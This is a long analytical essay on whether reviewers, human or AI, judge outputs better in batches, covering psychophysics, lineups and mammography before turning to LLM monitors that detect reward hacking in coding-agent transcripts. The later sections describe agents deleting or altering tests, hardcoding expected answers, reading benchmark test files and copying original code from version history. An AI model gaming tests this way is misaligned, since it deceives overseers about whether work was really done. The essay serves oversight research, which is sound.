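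Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They smelled three strips of paper, one with a stronger or weaker scent than the other two, and picked the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest, depending on the session. Averaged over six concentrations, they were right about 47% of the time when they picked the odd strip and 65% when they picked the strongest or weakest. When Frijters converted the results to d′ with the appropriate formula for each task, the difference was no longer significant. As a simple check on the conversion, Bi and Kuesten's *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods* gives a d′ of about 1 both for 64 right answers out of 100 when picking the strongest sample and for 42 out of 100 when picking the odd one.

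Another experiment found the same effect when people judged what they liked. People given two samples of distilled water and one of tap water chose the tap water as their favorite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one. A follow-up in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* gave some people a preference task with the same decision structure as the odd-one-out task, and the advantage disappeared. This counts against some researchers' interpretation of the first result as a sign that liking is more sensitive than detection.

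### What to ask a reviewer with a batch

These results suggest that a reviewer who knows what kind of fault to look for will gain more from a batch than one who only looks for differences. A reviewer asked "Which summary leaves out the most obligations?" knows which extreme to look for, while one asked "Which summary looks different?" might pick a summary that is unusually complete. A reviewer who knows that one summary differs in completeness, but not whether it is more or less complete than the rest, still has to look for the odd one out.

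The open question works even if nobody has foreseen the fault. Frijters counts this as a strength of the triangle test, and it matters for AI outputs, which can go wrong in unexpected ways. A reviewer could ask the open question first and then the specific one, so that the specific question doesn't narrow the search too soon.

Asking how different the odd item is can also help. Bradley and Harmon analysed 44 triangle tests of breakfast cereal, in which tasters found the odd sample 20 times. That was not quite enough to show a difference at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061). Including the tasters' ratings of how different the samples were lowered the p-value to 0.044. Bradley and Harmon noted that one or two examples couldn't establish how much the ratings help in general.

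Versfeld, Dai and Green showed in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task* that the best rule depends on how closely the readings are correlated, and that the usual odd-one-out rule suits highly correlated readings. Readings would be correlated in this way if whole batches varied together. For example, summaries of a complicated lease might all look suspicious, while summaries of a simple one all look fine. A reviewer then learns more from the differences within a batch than from how suspicious any one summary looks.

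The number of items in view also affects the two tasks differently. In *The roles of distractor noise and target certainty in search*, Santhi and Reeves briefly showed people arrays of coloured disks and measured performance by combining speed and accuracy. When the other disks had various colours and were not grouped, adding more of them made it harder to find a disk of a known colour but easier to find a disk of an unknown, odd colour. When the other disks were all the same colour, their number made little difference in either task.

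Santhi and Reeves argue that each extra disk adds noise, but in the odd-colour task it also helps to show what is normal. Similarly, a reviewer looking for an unspecified oddity may need several good outputs for comparison, while one looking for a known fault may not. However, each extra summary takes minutes to read, whereas disks take a fraction of a second to see.

### When faults are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

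A later experiment suggested that many of these misses were hasty key presses, because people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. But Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted in simulated baggage screening, even when people could make corrections. They attributed it to a stricter criterion rather than lower sensitivity. Several attempts to change the criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

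Radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

People can also miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

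Reviewers can reasonably require more evidence before flagging an output when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. If half of the outputs are faulty, the reviewer using the best criterion catches 84% of the faults. If only 1% are faulty, the reviewer using the best criterion catches about 10%, because a looser criterion would add more false alarms than hits. Where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm, managers need to tell reviewers so.

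A screen is more likely to contain a fault when it shows a batch of outputs instead of one. If 1% of outputs are faulty and the faults are independent, about 10% of screens showing ten outputs will contain a fault. If reviewers respond to how often a screen contains a fault, as people searching images seem to, they may flag outputs more readily. Nobody seems to have tested this with text, and the extra reading could cancel out the gain.

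### When one fault hides another

Finding one fault can lead people to miss the next. In an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues (1990), radiologists reported fewer of the existing abnormalities in chest X-rays when the experimenters added an artificial nodule. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", but being satisfied and stopping early isn't always the reason people miss the second fault. They may also look for more faults like the first, or have less attention to spare while they keep the first one in mind.

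Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) found the same effect in ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images. It was most likely when people expected one type of target to be rare and when they were under pressure to work quickly. The researchers gave the example of a screener who easily spots a water bottle in a suitcase and may miss a box cutter as a result.

A reviewer who spots a misspelled name in a lease summary could likewise miss a wrong notice period. In a batch of four, a reviewer who finds one bad summary may also stop looking and pass the other three. Asking for "the odd one out" encourages this because it implies that only one is bad. Reviewers who have to give a verdict on every output, or work through a list of clauses, have a reason to keep checking.

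### Batch reading of mammograms

*The Use of Batch Reading to Improve the Performance of Screening Mammography* (Burnside et al., 2005) compared reading women's images one at a time in an uninterrupted batch with reading them between other tasks during a normal working day. Radiologists who read in batches recalled fewer women for further tests, with no significant change in the number of cancers found. Fewer distractions probably explain the improvement.

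A long run could also make readers less accurate if they become less alert towards the end. The CO-OPS trial tested a way to reduce this effect in English breast screening, where two readers check each mammogram. In half of the batches, the second reader worked through the cases in reverse order, so that no woman's images came last for both readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported the results for about 1.2 million women in 2016. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same.

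An organisation that reviews AI outputs could therefore give reviewers uninterrupted time without showing them outputs side by side. If reviewers become faster or raise fewer false alarms after a switch to batches, the uninterrupted time may explain the improvement better than comparison does.

### Police lineups

The largest body of experiments on showing items together or one at a time concerns eyewitnesses. A police lineup contains one suspect and several fillers, people the police know are innocent. In the United States it usually consists of six photographs. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all of them together. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees them one at a time and decides on each before seeing the next.

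The case for sequential lineups began with the worry that witnesses choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there. *What Do We Know About Eyewitness Identification?* (Wells, 1993) described a test with 200 witnesses to a staged crime. When the lineup included the culprit, 54% picked the culprit, 25% picked someone else and 21% picked nobody. When the experimenters removed the culprit's photograph without replacing it, 68% picked someone else. Most of the witnesses who would have chosen the culprit apparently chose the next best match instead.

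Showing the photographs one at a time, in a sequential lineup, makes this kind of comparison harder. Lindsay and Wells (1985) found that it reduced identifications of an innocent suspect from 43% to 17%, while identifications of the culprit fell only from 58% to 50%. Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) combined the results of 72 tests, which had 13,143 participants in total. In the 27 tests with the most complete design, sequential lineups reduced correct identifications by 8 percentage points and errors in lineups without the culprit by 22 points. Many American police forces adopted the method.

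Supporters often measured success by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. But this ratio tends to rise as people become more cautious. Ann and Ben, the imaginary reviewers from earlier, have nearly the same sensitivity, yet Ann's ratio is 60/10, or 6, and Ben's is 80/25, or 3.2. The ratios differ only because Ann flags less readily.

Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) compared correct and false identifications at every level of confidence. In three experiments, witnesses appeared better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when they saw the photographs together rather than one at a time.

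Wixted and Mickes (2014) proposed an explanation based on the features that everyone in a lineup shares. If the witness described a young man with a beard, the police will choose fillers who also fit that description, so youth and a beard can't help to distinguish the culprit from an innocent suspect. A witness who sees all six photographs together can notice that everyone shares these features and ignore them, but one who sees only the first photograph may take the beard as a sign of guilt.

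A simplified version shows why ignoring a feature can help. Suppose a witness's sense of recognition is the sum of three features, each with a noise variance of 1. One feature is shared by everyone in the lineup. The other two are each one unit higher, on average, for the culprit than for an innocent suspect. Using all three features gives

d′ = 2/√3 = 1.15

while ignoring the shared one gives

d′ = 2/√2 = 1.41

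The shared feature adds noise but no information, so the witness does better without it.

Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) ran an experiment with 8,925 people in which the culprit had a distinctive mark on the face, such as a scar. Witnesses were better at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones when the experimenters gave every filler the same mark, or hid that area on every face, than when only the suspect had the mark. This supports the idea that witnesses discount features that all the faces share, but it doesn't show that simultaneous lineups are better than sequential ones, because the experiment didn't compare them.

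Defenders of sequential lineups object to the new analysis. Wells, Smalarz and Smith (2015) argued that it doesn't measure how well witnesses can tell the culprit from other people, because it counts only choices of the suspect. When a mistaken witness picks a filler, an innocent suspect is protected even though the witness's memory is no better. Kaesler and colleagues (2020) modelled choices of fillers as well, using data from many earlier studies and a new experiment. They found that sequential lineups made witnesses more cautious but had little or no effect on their underlying ability to recognise the culprit, which counts against claims that either format is more accurate.

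Field evidence is also mixed. Wells, Steblay and Dysart (2015) studied 494 witnesses to real crimes in four American police jurisdictions, randomly assigning each witness to a simultaneous or sequential lineup. About 25% identified the suspect, with no significant difference between the two types. Witnesses picked a filler in 18% of simultaneous lineups and 11% of sequential ones. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the experiment couldn't show which method led to more correct identifications. Amendola and Wixted (2015) looked at the other evidence against some of these suspects and concluded that the results favoured simultaneous lineups.

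In 2014 a committee of the US National Academies declined to endorse either method and urged caution about changing existing procedures. Both sides largely accept that witnesses are more willing to choose someone when they see the photographs together, but disagree about whether witnesses are also better at choosing the right person.

### How far text resembles these materials

The comparison with lineups works best when the outputs in a batch are closely matched. Four summaries of the same lease have the same subject and parties and cover most of the same clauses, so a reviewer can concentrate on the differences. But a lineup contains at most one culprit, because the police choose fillers they know to be innocent, while any number of the summaries can be faulty and nobody has checked them in advance. If all four give the wrong notice period, a reviewer who looks only at the differences will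 miss the error.

Text also differs from smells and tones in how well it fits the formulas for the odd one out, which assume that impressions vary smoothly and overlap. That may be roughly true of completeness or clarity, but a reviewer who reads the notice clauses can easily see that 30 and 60 are different numbers. The difficulty is knowing which one is right, and the models of perception don't address that.

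Reviewers of text can often check a source. A reviewer who sees two different notice periods can open the lease, whereas a witness can't watch the crime again, and the people in Frijters's experiment could smell each strip only once. Findings about searches for rare targets and second faults may apply more directly, since a reviewer also has to find a few faults among many sound passages and decide when to stop looking.

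## Language models looking for faults in groups of outputs

AI agents now do programming tasks that take dozens of commands and file edits. Companies use other language models to check the transcripts, the records of what an agent did and said. One fault they look for is reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a task's test without properly doing the task. For example, it might delete a test that its program fails, or write a program that contains the expected answers instead of calculating them.

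### The TRACE benchmark

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models detect reward hacking better when they see several transcripts at once. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, of which 268 contain reward hacking, of 54 kinds, and 249 are benign. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 invented all the sessions, including the user's messages and the results of each command. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about 19%. The remaining transcripts average 26 messages.

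The experimenters gave six models transcripts one at a time or in groups of 5 or 10, and set the share of benign transcripts at 25%, 50% or 90%. The models had to give a verdict on every transcript and describe any hack in their own words. The experimenters ran each test three times with different random groups.

GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, with a rate 34 percentage points higher in groups of ten than on single transcripts. On single transcripts, everything it flagged was a real hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

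A second measure, the match rate, shows how well a model's description fits the kind of hack in the transcript. On single transcripts, all six models had match rates between 35% and 41%. The rate was about 35% higher in groups of five, and the further gain from five to ten was smaller. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that ten long transcripts may overload a model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar problem. Tied scores became more common in seven of eight settings when a judge checked all the criteria for one answer in a single prompt instead of one by one.

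The match rate also rose with the share of benign transcripts for every model. These results for group size and benign share are less reliable than they appear, because another copy of Claude Opus 4.5 decided which descriptions matched, and it was given the right labels and told to be generous. The paper also gives GPT-5.2's match rate on single transcripts as 61% in one place, but gives a range of 35% to 41% in another.

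Models were much better at recognising mechanical hacks than ones they could spot only by understanding what the user wanted. Match rates were between 60% and 95% for hacks such as altering tests or recognising specific test inputs, and between 0% and 40% for hacks such as padding code with comments to make it look well documented or copying a solution from the web. Some of this gap may come from the labels. The models often called bad code poor engineering rather than reward hacking, which is defensible for a program with too many comments. The engineers also rejected more transcripts about the more subjective hacks.

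### What a detection rate of 63% means

Deshpande and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks in TRACE. But they define the detection rate as a macro F1 score, which also depends on the verdicts on benign transcripts, so the share of hacks found could be much lower than 63%.

The table shows two imaginary reviewers who check all 517 transcripts and get the same detection rates as GPT-5.2.

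| Reviewer | Hacks flagged (of 268) | Benign transcripts flagged (of 249) | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35 (13%) | 4 (2%) | 45% | 1.0 |
| Readier to flag | 115 (43%) | 30 (12%) | 63% | 1.0 |

Like Ann and Ben earlier, the two reviewers differ only in how readily they flag transcripts. A change of criterion could therefore produce the whole improvement from 45% to 63%, with no gain in sensitivity. Someone who tossed a coin for each transcript would score about 50%, so a score of 45% on the full set would suggest that the reviewer flags too little or too much.

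The wording of the task could have caused such a change. The one detection prompt in the paper describes the task as analysing several transcripts "to detect reward hacking outliers". A model given this prompt and ten transcripts may assume that at least one is a hack. A single transcript can't be an outlier because there are no others to compare it with. The large gain by Claude Opus 4.5, the most cautious model, also fits this explanation.

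The paper doesn't give hit rates and false-alarm rates for each group size, which would settle the question. It does report that only 3.5% of the benign transcripts in one analysis were judged to be hacking by every model, but any one model's false-alarm rate could be much higher.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how badly the share of faults a judge flags can mislead on its own. Mohammadi took correct runs of a simulated support desk, added one fault to each, and showed a mid-sized judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, exactly as often as it flagged the correct runs they came from. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the original runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero for these four faults. TRACE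 has no such pairs, but comparing flag rates on its hacked and benign transcripts could provide a similar check.

### Other explanations for the gain

Deshpande and colleagues compare their groups to the attempts produced by a common training method, in which a model tries the same task many times. Those attempts would form a matched batch, but the groups in TRACE were mixed batches. The experimenters had told Claude Opus 4.5 to invent a distinctive scenario for each transcript and then grouped the transcripts at random, so one might concern a payment system and the next a robot's sensors. The models reviewing them therefore could not spot a hack by seeing how another agent had handled the same task.

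In a batch that covers different tasks, most of the differences between transcripts come from the tasks. *Taxi* (2026) measured this for agents that investigate whether reported security flaws are real. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, two different models investigating the same flaw had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for one model investigating two different flaws and 0.23 for unrelated runs. Most of the unusual runs were not failures. Many involved test files or configuration, and in most of those the agent correctly decided that the code was not in real use.

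A mixed batch might still help by showing a model what ordinary work looks like, which would fit the better results with more benign transcripts. But asking the model for outliers could also explain those results. When only 25% of the transcripts in a group of ten are benign, seven or eight are hacks, so the benign ones are the outliers.

The extra transcripts might also help even if the model doesn't compare them, by reminding it what reward hacking involves. An experiment could test this by showing a model the same ten transcripts but asking about only the last one, or by replacing the other nine with written examples of hacks. Another condition could use ten attempts at the same task, to test whether matched batches work better than mixed ones.

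Another problem is that the transcripts were synthetic. The experimenters asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write benign sessions with thorough work, proper testing and honest reporting, and hacked sessions with a subtle hack that emerged gradually. This may have created differences in style that are obvious across ten transcripts but hard to notice in one. The instructions for benign sessions also required relative file paths, such as "./src", while those for hacked sessions only required realistic ones. The experimenters later removed personal information from the transcripts, which may have hidden this clue. In real use, one agent would produce both the honest and dishonest work, so such clues would be less common.

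### Later results on single transcripts

The six models in TRACE date from around the end of 2025, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the group experiment on current models. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) mention the group result but gave their models one transcript at a time. They asked the models for the probability of reward hacking, from 0 to 100, and counted an answer of 50 or more as a flag.

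Their results suggest that the original score for single transcripts was unusually low. Five mostly small or cheap models correctly classified 76% to 83% of the transcripts from TRACE and MALT, another collection of agent transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 82.5% correctly, so it must have been right on at least roughly 68% of the TRACE transcripts, even if it made no mistakes on the 419 from MALT. GPT-5.2's macro F1 of 45% on single transcripts implies an accuracy below 60%, if those transcripts had the same mix of hacked and benign as the whole benchmark. Asking a better question about single transcripts may therefore produce some of the improvement that Deshpande and colleagues attribute to showing transcripts in groups.

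Results on single transcripts also vary widely between datasets. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that a language model judging single transcripts from another collection reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run. Quan and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.72 for a small Qwen model on TRACE, its lowest score across their six sources.

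In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judging single transcripts was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than guessing. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper's explanation is that a transcript shows what an agent tried to do but may not show whether that affected the score. A second transcript with the same gap would not supply the missing evidence, but the grading program's code might.

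Some developers already have judges compare outputs in groups. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, can put all the transcripts in one prompt and have a judge rank them, as one of its defences against reward hacking. The toolkit's description doesn't report a test of whether this works. A strict ranking, like pairwise preferences, can't show that every transcript is a hack.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

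In TRACE, a model reads whole transcripts and gives the verdicts itself. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) instead uses models to sort many small actions and leaves the verdicts to people. The tool looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group of transcripts than in another. The groups could come from several models attempting the same benchmark, or from one model attempting two versions of a task.

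1. The tool splits each transcript into actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and why. It leaves out names specific to the project, so that opening a file in two different programs produces nearly the same summary.
3. Another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
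4. The tool uses the embeddings to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
5. For each point on the map, it calculates how densely one group's actions cluster there and subtracts the average density for the other groups.
6. Areas where the chosen group has more than its share appear in red. A person clicks on actions in those areas, reads them and decides whether anything is wrong.

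For step 5, the formula for group A at point p is

difference(p) = density of A at p − average density of the other groups at p

For people who would rather work through a list, the tool also suggests an order. It starts with the action where the difference is greatest. It then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score, which is a weight based on the difference multiplied by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. This stops the list from filling with near-copies of the first action.

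The summaries matter because, without them, actions tend to cluster by project. The full process cost about $35 for nearly 12,000 actions.

### What Hodoscope found

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software library. The organisers had left the library's version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. The map showed a cluster of history searches by the model MiniMax-M2.5. These searches made up about 17% of the model's actions.

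The organisers then removed the history and ran the test again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the reported scores are close to multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that the benchmark had only 16 tasks. If so, a loss of 12.5 points is two tasks and could be chance for any one model, but MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

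The tool also rediscovered two known problems. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, it found GPT-5 altering tests and adding special cases to programs. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, it found that iQuest-Coder had searched the version history for the official solutions, although these searches made up only 2% of the model's actions.

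The researchers measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating, and averaged the counts over ten runs.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

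Compared with random order, the full tool reduced the number of actions by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reading the most common kinds of action within the suspect group worked almost as well.

The count also applies only if the reviewer already knows which group to search and recognises the problem. Someone who didn't suspect MiniMax-M2.5 would have had to look through the actions of 15 models. A reviewer who found the problem might still miss its significance. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the history searches, it called the search "a routine investigation step" until they explained the trick.

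Hodoscope is better for discovering a new kind of fault than for judging each transcript, because finding the first case doesn't mean finding them all. On Commit0, an average of 5.6 of the first 20 actions on the list were cheating, compared with only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench.

Once people know about a fault, they can describe it to a model that reviews transcripts one at a time. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of four such models. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1, and hardly changed for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93. The researchers suggest that the examples may have drawn its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

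### Why the reference group has to behave differently

If MiniMax-M2.5 and all the other models had searched the version history in 17% of their actions, the difference in the formula would have been zero. The cluster would still have been on the map, but the area would not have turned red to mark it as unusual. Hodoscope is also likely to miss a fault that occurs in only one or two transcripts, because a few points don't form a visible cluster.

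Omissions are hard to detect for a similar reason. An agent that skips a safety check leaves no action to put on the map. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each step of a run with a reference built from successful runs, and notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide a closer reference, but they can also share a fault. *AgentSpy* (2026) compares three runs of the same task and measures how similar they are. The researchers manually inspected 88 sets of three runs that had all passed every test. They found unrequested network access in eight sets, and in six an agent had read the benchmark's test files. If an agent does either of these things in only one run, that run will probably look different from the others. But in all three runs of one citation task, an agent using GPT-5.6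 Terra opened only the introductory file of the software package it was supposed to use, so comparing those runs would not reveal the shortcut.

Another way of grouping outputs also depends on variety among them. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, calculate how a model's internal settings would have to change to make each of its answers more likely. They sort the answers into two clusters by these changes, and a reviewer labels each cluster after reading 16 examples. On logic problems, the method reached an F1 of about 80%, compared with about 40% for a language model that read the answers' reasoning. Its performance fell once more than 90% of the answers were reward hacks, because the clustering method tends to split the answers more evenly than that.

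### Scoring several solutions jointly

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used groups of solutions to mathematics problems to find the first wrong step in each solution. To train a model for this without human labels, they used the labels that were most plausible according to another language model, Qwen2.5-14B.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the language model gives probabilities of 90%, 40% and 70% that they are correct, assuming that the earlier steps are. The probability of each possible verdict is then

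first error in step 1: 0.1 = 10%

first error in step 2: 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%

first error in step 3: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 11%

no error: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 25%

The most plausible verdict is that step 2 contains the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which ranks the verdicts in the same order.

For joint scoring, the researchers put about 13 solutions into one prompt, with a proposed verdict on each. The language model judged each solution after seeing the earlier ones and their verdicts, and the researchers averaged the scores across the batch. They then trained a new model to propose verdicts that score well together. After training, the new model judged solutions one at a time.

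The table compares this trained model with the original language model judging solutions one at a time. For wrong solutions, a verdict counts as correct only if it identifies the step with the first error. F1 here combines the two accuracies.

| Problems | Wrong solutions, original → trained | Correct solutions, original → trained | F1, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 37% → 44% | 75% → 89% | 49.8 → 58.3 |
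| MATH (competitions) | 33% → 41% | 61% → 72% | 42.8 → 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% → 35% | 46% → 55% | 29.4 → 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 19% → 34% | 44% → 48% | 26.6 → 39.8 |

Accuracy rose for both wrong and correct solutions on all four sets. Unlike the TRACE result, this gain can't come only from the model reporting errors more readily, because that would have lowered its accuracy on correct solutions.

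Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the gain to joint scoring, but the new model also had extra training that the original did not. Training another model on verdicts that score well when each solution is scored separately would show how much joint scoring contributed. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model judges better when it sees several solutions at once, because the final model saw only one.

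In early tests, joint scoring had a serious fault. The score could become very high when every solution in a batch had the same verdict, such as "no error" or "first error in step 1", even if those verdicts were wrong. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a run of solutions marked correct makes the same verdict more likely for the next solution, whatever it contains.

The researchers corrected this by subtracting a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the verdicts in a batch fell into those two categories, with somewhat more weight for longer solutions. The penalty can penalize accurate verdicts if nearly all the solutions in a batch are correct. However, it was mild, and changing the threshold did not significantly affect the trained model's performance.

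## Whether the verdict on one output depends on the others

Side-by-side review lets other outputs influence the verdict on each one. This is useful when a reviewer notices an omission in one lease summary by comparing it with another, but it is a problem when the other outputs are irrelevant to the one under review.

A reviewer's verdicts are separable if the verdict on each item doesn't depend on the other items in the batch or on the item's position. Separable verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. For example, if a reviewer passes every item, the verdicts are separable but the reviewer catches no errors.

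Separability matters most when each verdict affects someone. Suppose an AI judge marks exam answers in batches of 25. If its verdict on one answer depends on the others in the batch, two students who write the same answer can get different marks because one of them shared a batch with stronger answers. An auditor who re-marks a sample puts the answers into new batches, and can't tell whether a mark changed because of a mistake or because of the new batch. Appeals have the same problem, because a second marker who sees one answer alone is not repeating the first marker's task.

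### The same items in new batches

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested separability on three tasks. Language models rated social-media comments for harm, marked students' answers to science questions, and guessed customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. Each task had 2,000 items, all written by people. Xie and Alanwar turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision: whether a comment was at least insulting or harassing, whether an answer was fully correct, and whether a review had four stars or more.

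Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in three sets of random batches of 25. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did the same for comments and answers. The models replied with numbers and no written reasoning.

Any edit to a prompt changes some verdicts. The experimenters therefore also kept the batches the same and renamed the items' labels, reworded the instructions, or ran the prompts one at a time. The last column of the table gives the largest effect of these trivial changes for each model.

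| Task and models | Decisions changed by new random batches | Decisions changed by a trivial edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments, smaller models | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Student answers, smaller models | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings, smaller models | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |
| Harmful comments, larger models | 8.4–14.6% | 2.6–5.5% |
| Student answers, larger models | 5.9–10.6% | 1.8–4.7% |

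For example, one student wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance, which matches the reference answer. Qwen3-4B marked this correct when it graded the answer alone and in one random batch, but partly correct in two other random batches. The prompt had stated that each answer is graded on its own, so such a statement isn't enough to keep the other answers from affecting the verdict.

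A standard accuracy check would have missed most of this. For the smaller models, batching changed the AUC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on comments and answers. For the larger models, the AUC on comments even rose. The reason is that two runs can make equally many errors on different items. For a yes-or-no question,

share of decisions that differ = errors in run 1 + errors in run 2 − 2 × errors made in both

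Suppose two runs each get 25 of 100 items wrong, and 15 of those errors are the same. Both runs are 75% accurate, but they disagree on 20 items because each makes 10 errors that the other doesn't.

The AUC also doesn't reflect changes in the threshold for flagging a comment. The smaller Gemma-4 model flagged 49% of comments when it reviewed them one at a time and only 31% in batches, although its AUC rose slightly. A comment near the threshold would have been much more likely to stay online if the model had reviewed it in a batch.

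Star ratings were the exception because the task was easy. New batches changed the exact rating for 16% to 21% of reviews, but few changes moved a review from three stars or fewer to four or more, or the reverse. On the two harder tasks, new batches changed 14% to 38% of the decisions that a model had low confidence in when it saw the item alone, and 6% to 21% of those it had high confidence in. A model's confidence therefore only partly protects its decisions from the effect of the batch.

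Larger models from other companies, and models that reason before each verdict, may behave differently. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% of its decisions about comments and Qwen3-8B changed 15.5%.

### Order, position and membership

Putting an item in a new random batch changes which other items share the prompt (membership), the order of those items, and the item's own position. Xie and Alanwar separated these three changes by varying some and holding the others fixed, as in their test of Qwen3-8B on harmful comments.

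| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order and position | 12.8% |
| Order and membership | 13.0% |
| Order, position and membership | 14.9% |

Adding a change of membership to the first row raises the figure by 2.1 points, so membership alone accounts for about 14% of the changed decisions. Adding a change of position to the second row raises it by 1.9 points. Nearly all of the remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the other items. Across the five smaller models and both harder tasks, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the changes and membership for 0% to 14%.

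Order matters because a language model writes its verdicts from first to last. By the time it judges the twelfth of 25 items, it has read all 25 and written eleven verdicts. Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions on the item in first place, which has no verdicts before it, and 10% to 12% of decisions on items in the other positions tested.

To find out what causes the effect, the experimenters stopped a model just before it wrote a verdict and edited what came before. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. Some of these changes may have come from confusion, because the verdicts no longer matched the texts. But lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level changed as many as 54% of decisions for one model, which suggests that a judge that starts too leniently or too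 harshly can stay that way through the batch.

### Why small shifts change many decisions

Suppose a model gives each item a hidden score and answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold. The other items in the batch nudge the score up or down. A nudge changes the decision only if the score was already close to the threshold, and a nudge twice as large reaches about twice as many items. Variance goes up with the square of the nudge, so the share of changed decisions goes up with the square root of the variance. If the threshold is in the middle of the scores and the scores follow a bell curve, then

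share of decisions changed ≈ √(2D) / π

where D is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch. If D is 1%, about 4.5% of decisions change. If D is 10%, about 14% change. The AUC falls roughly in proportion to D itself, so an effect too small to show up in the AUC can still change one decision in twenty.

The square root also makes the problem hard to reduce. Halving the number of changed decisions requires cutting the variance to a quarter.

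### Evidence in favour of batching

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models classify 3,962 tweets, one at a time and in batches of up to 1,000. Six of the eight lost less than two percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100, while costs fell by more than 80%. When sorting tweets by topic, several models became more accurate in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets clarified the boundaries between categories. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in very large batches.

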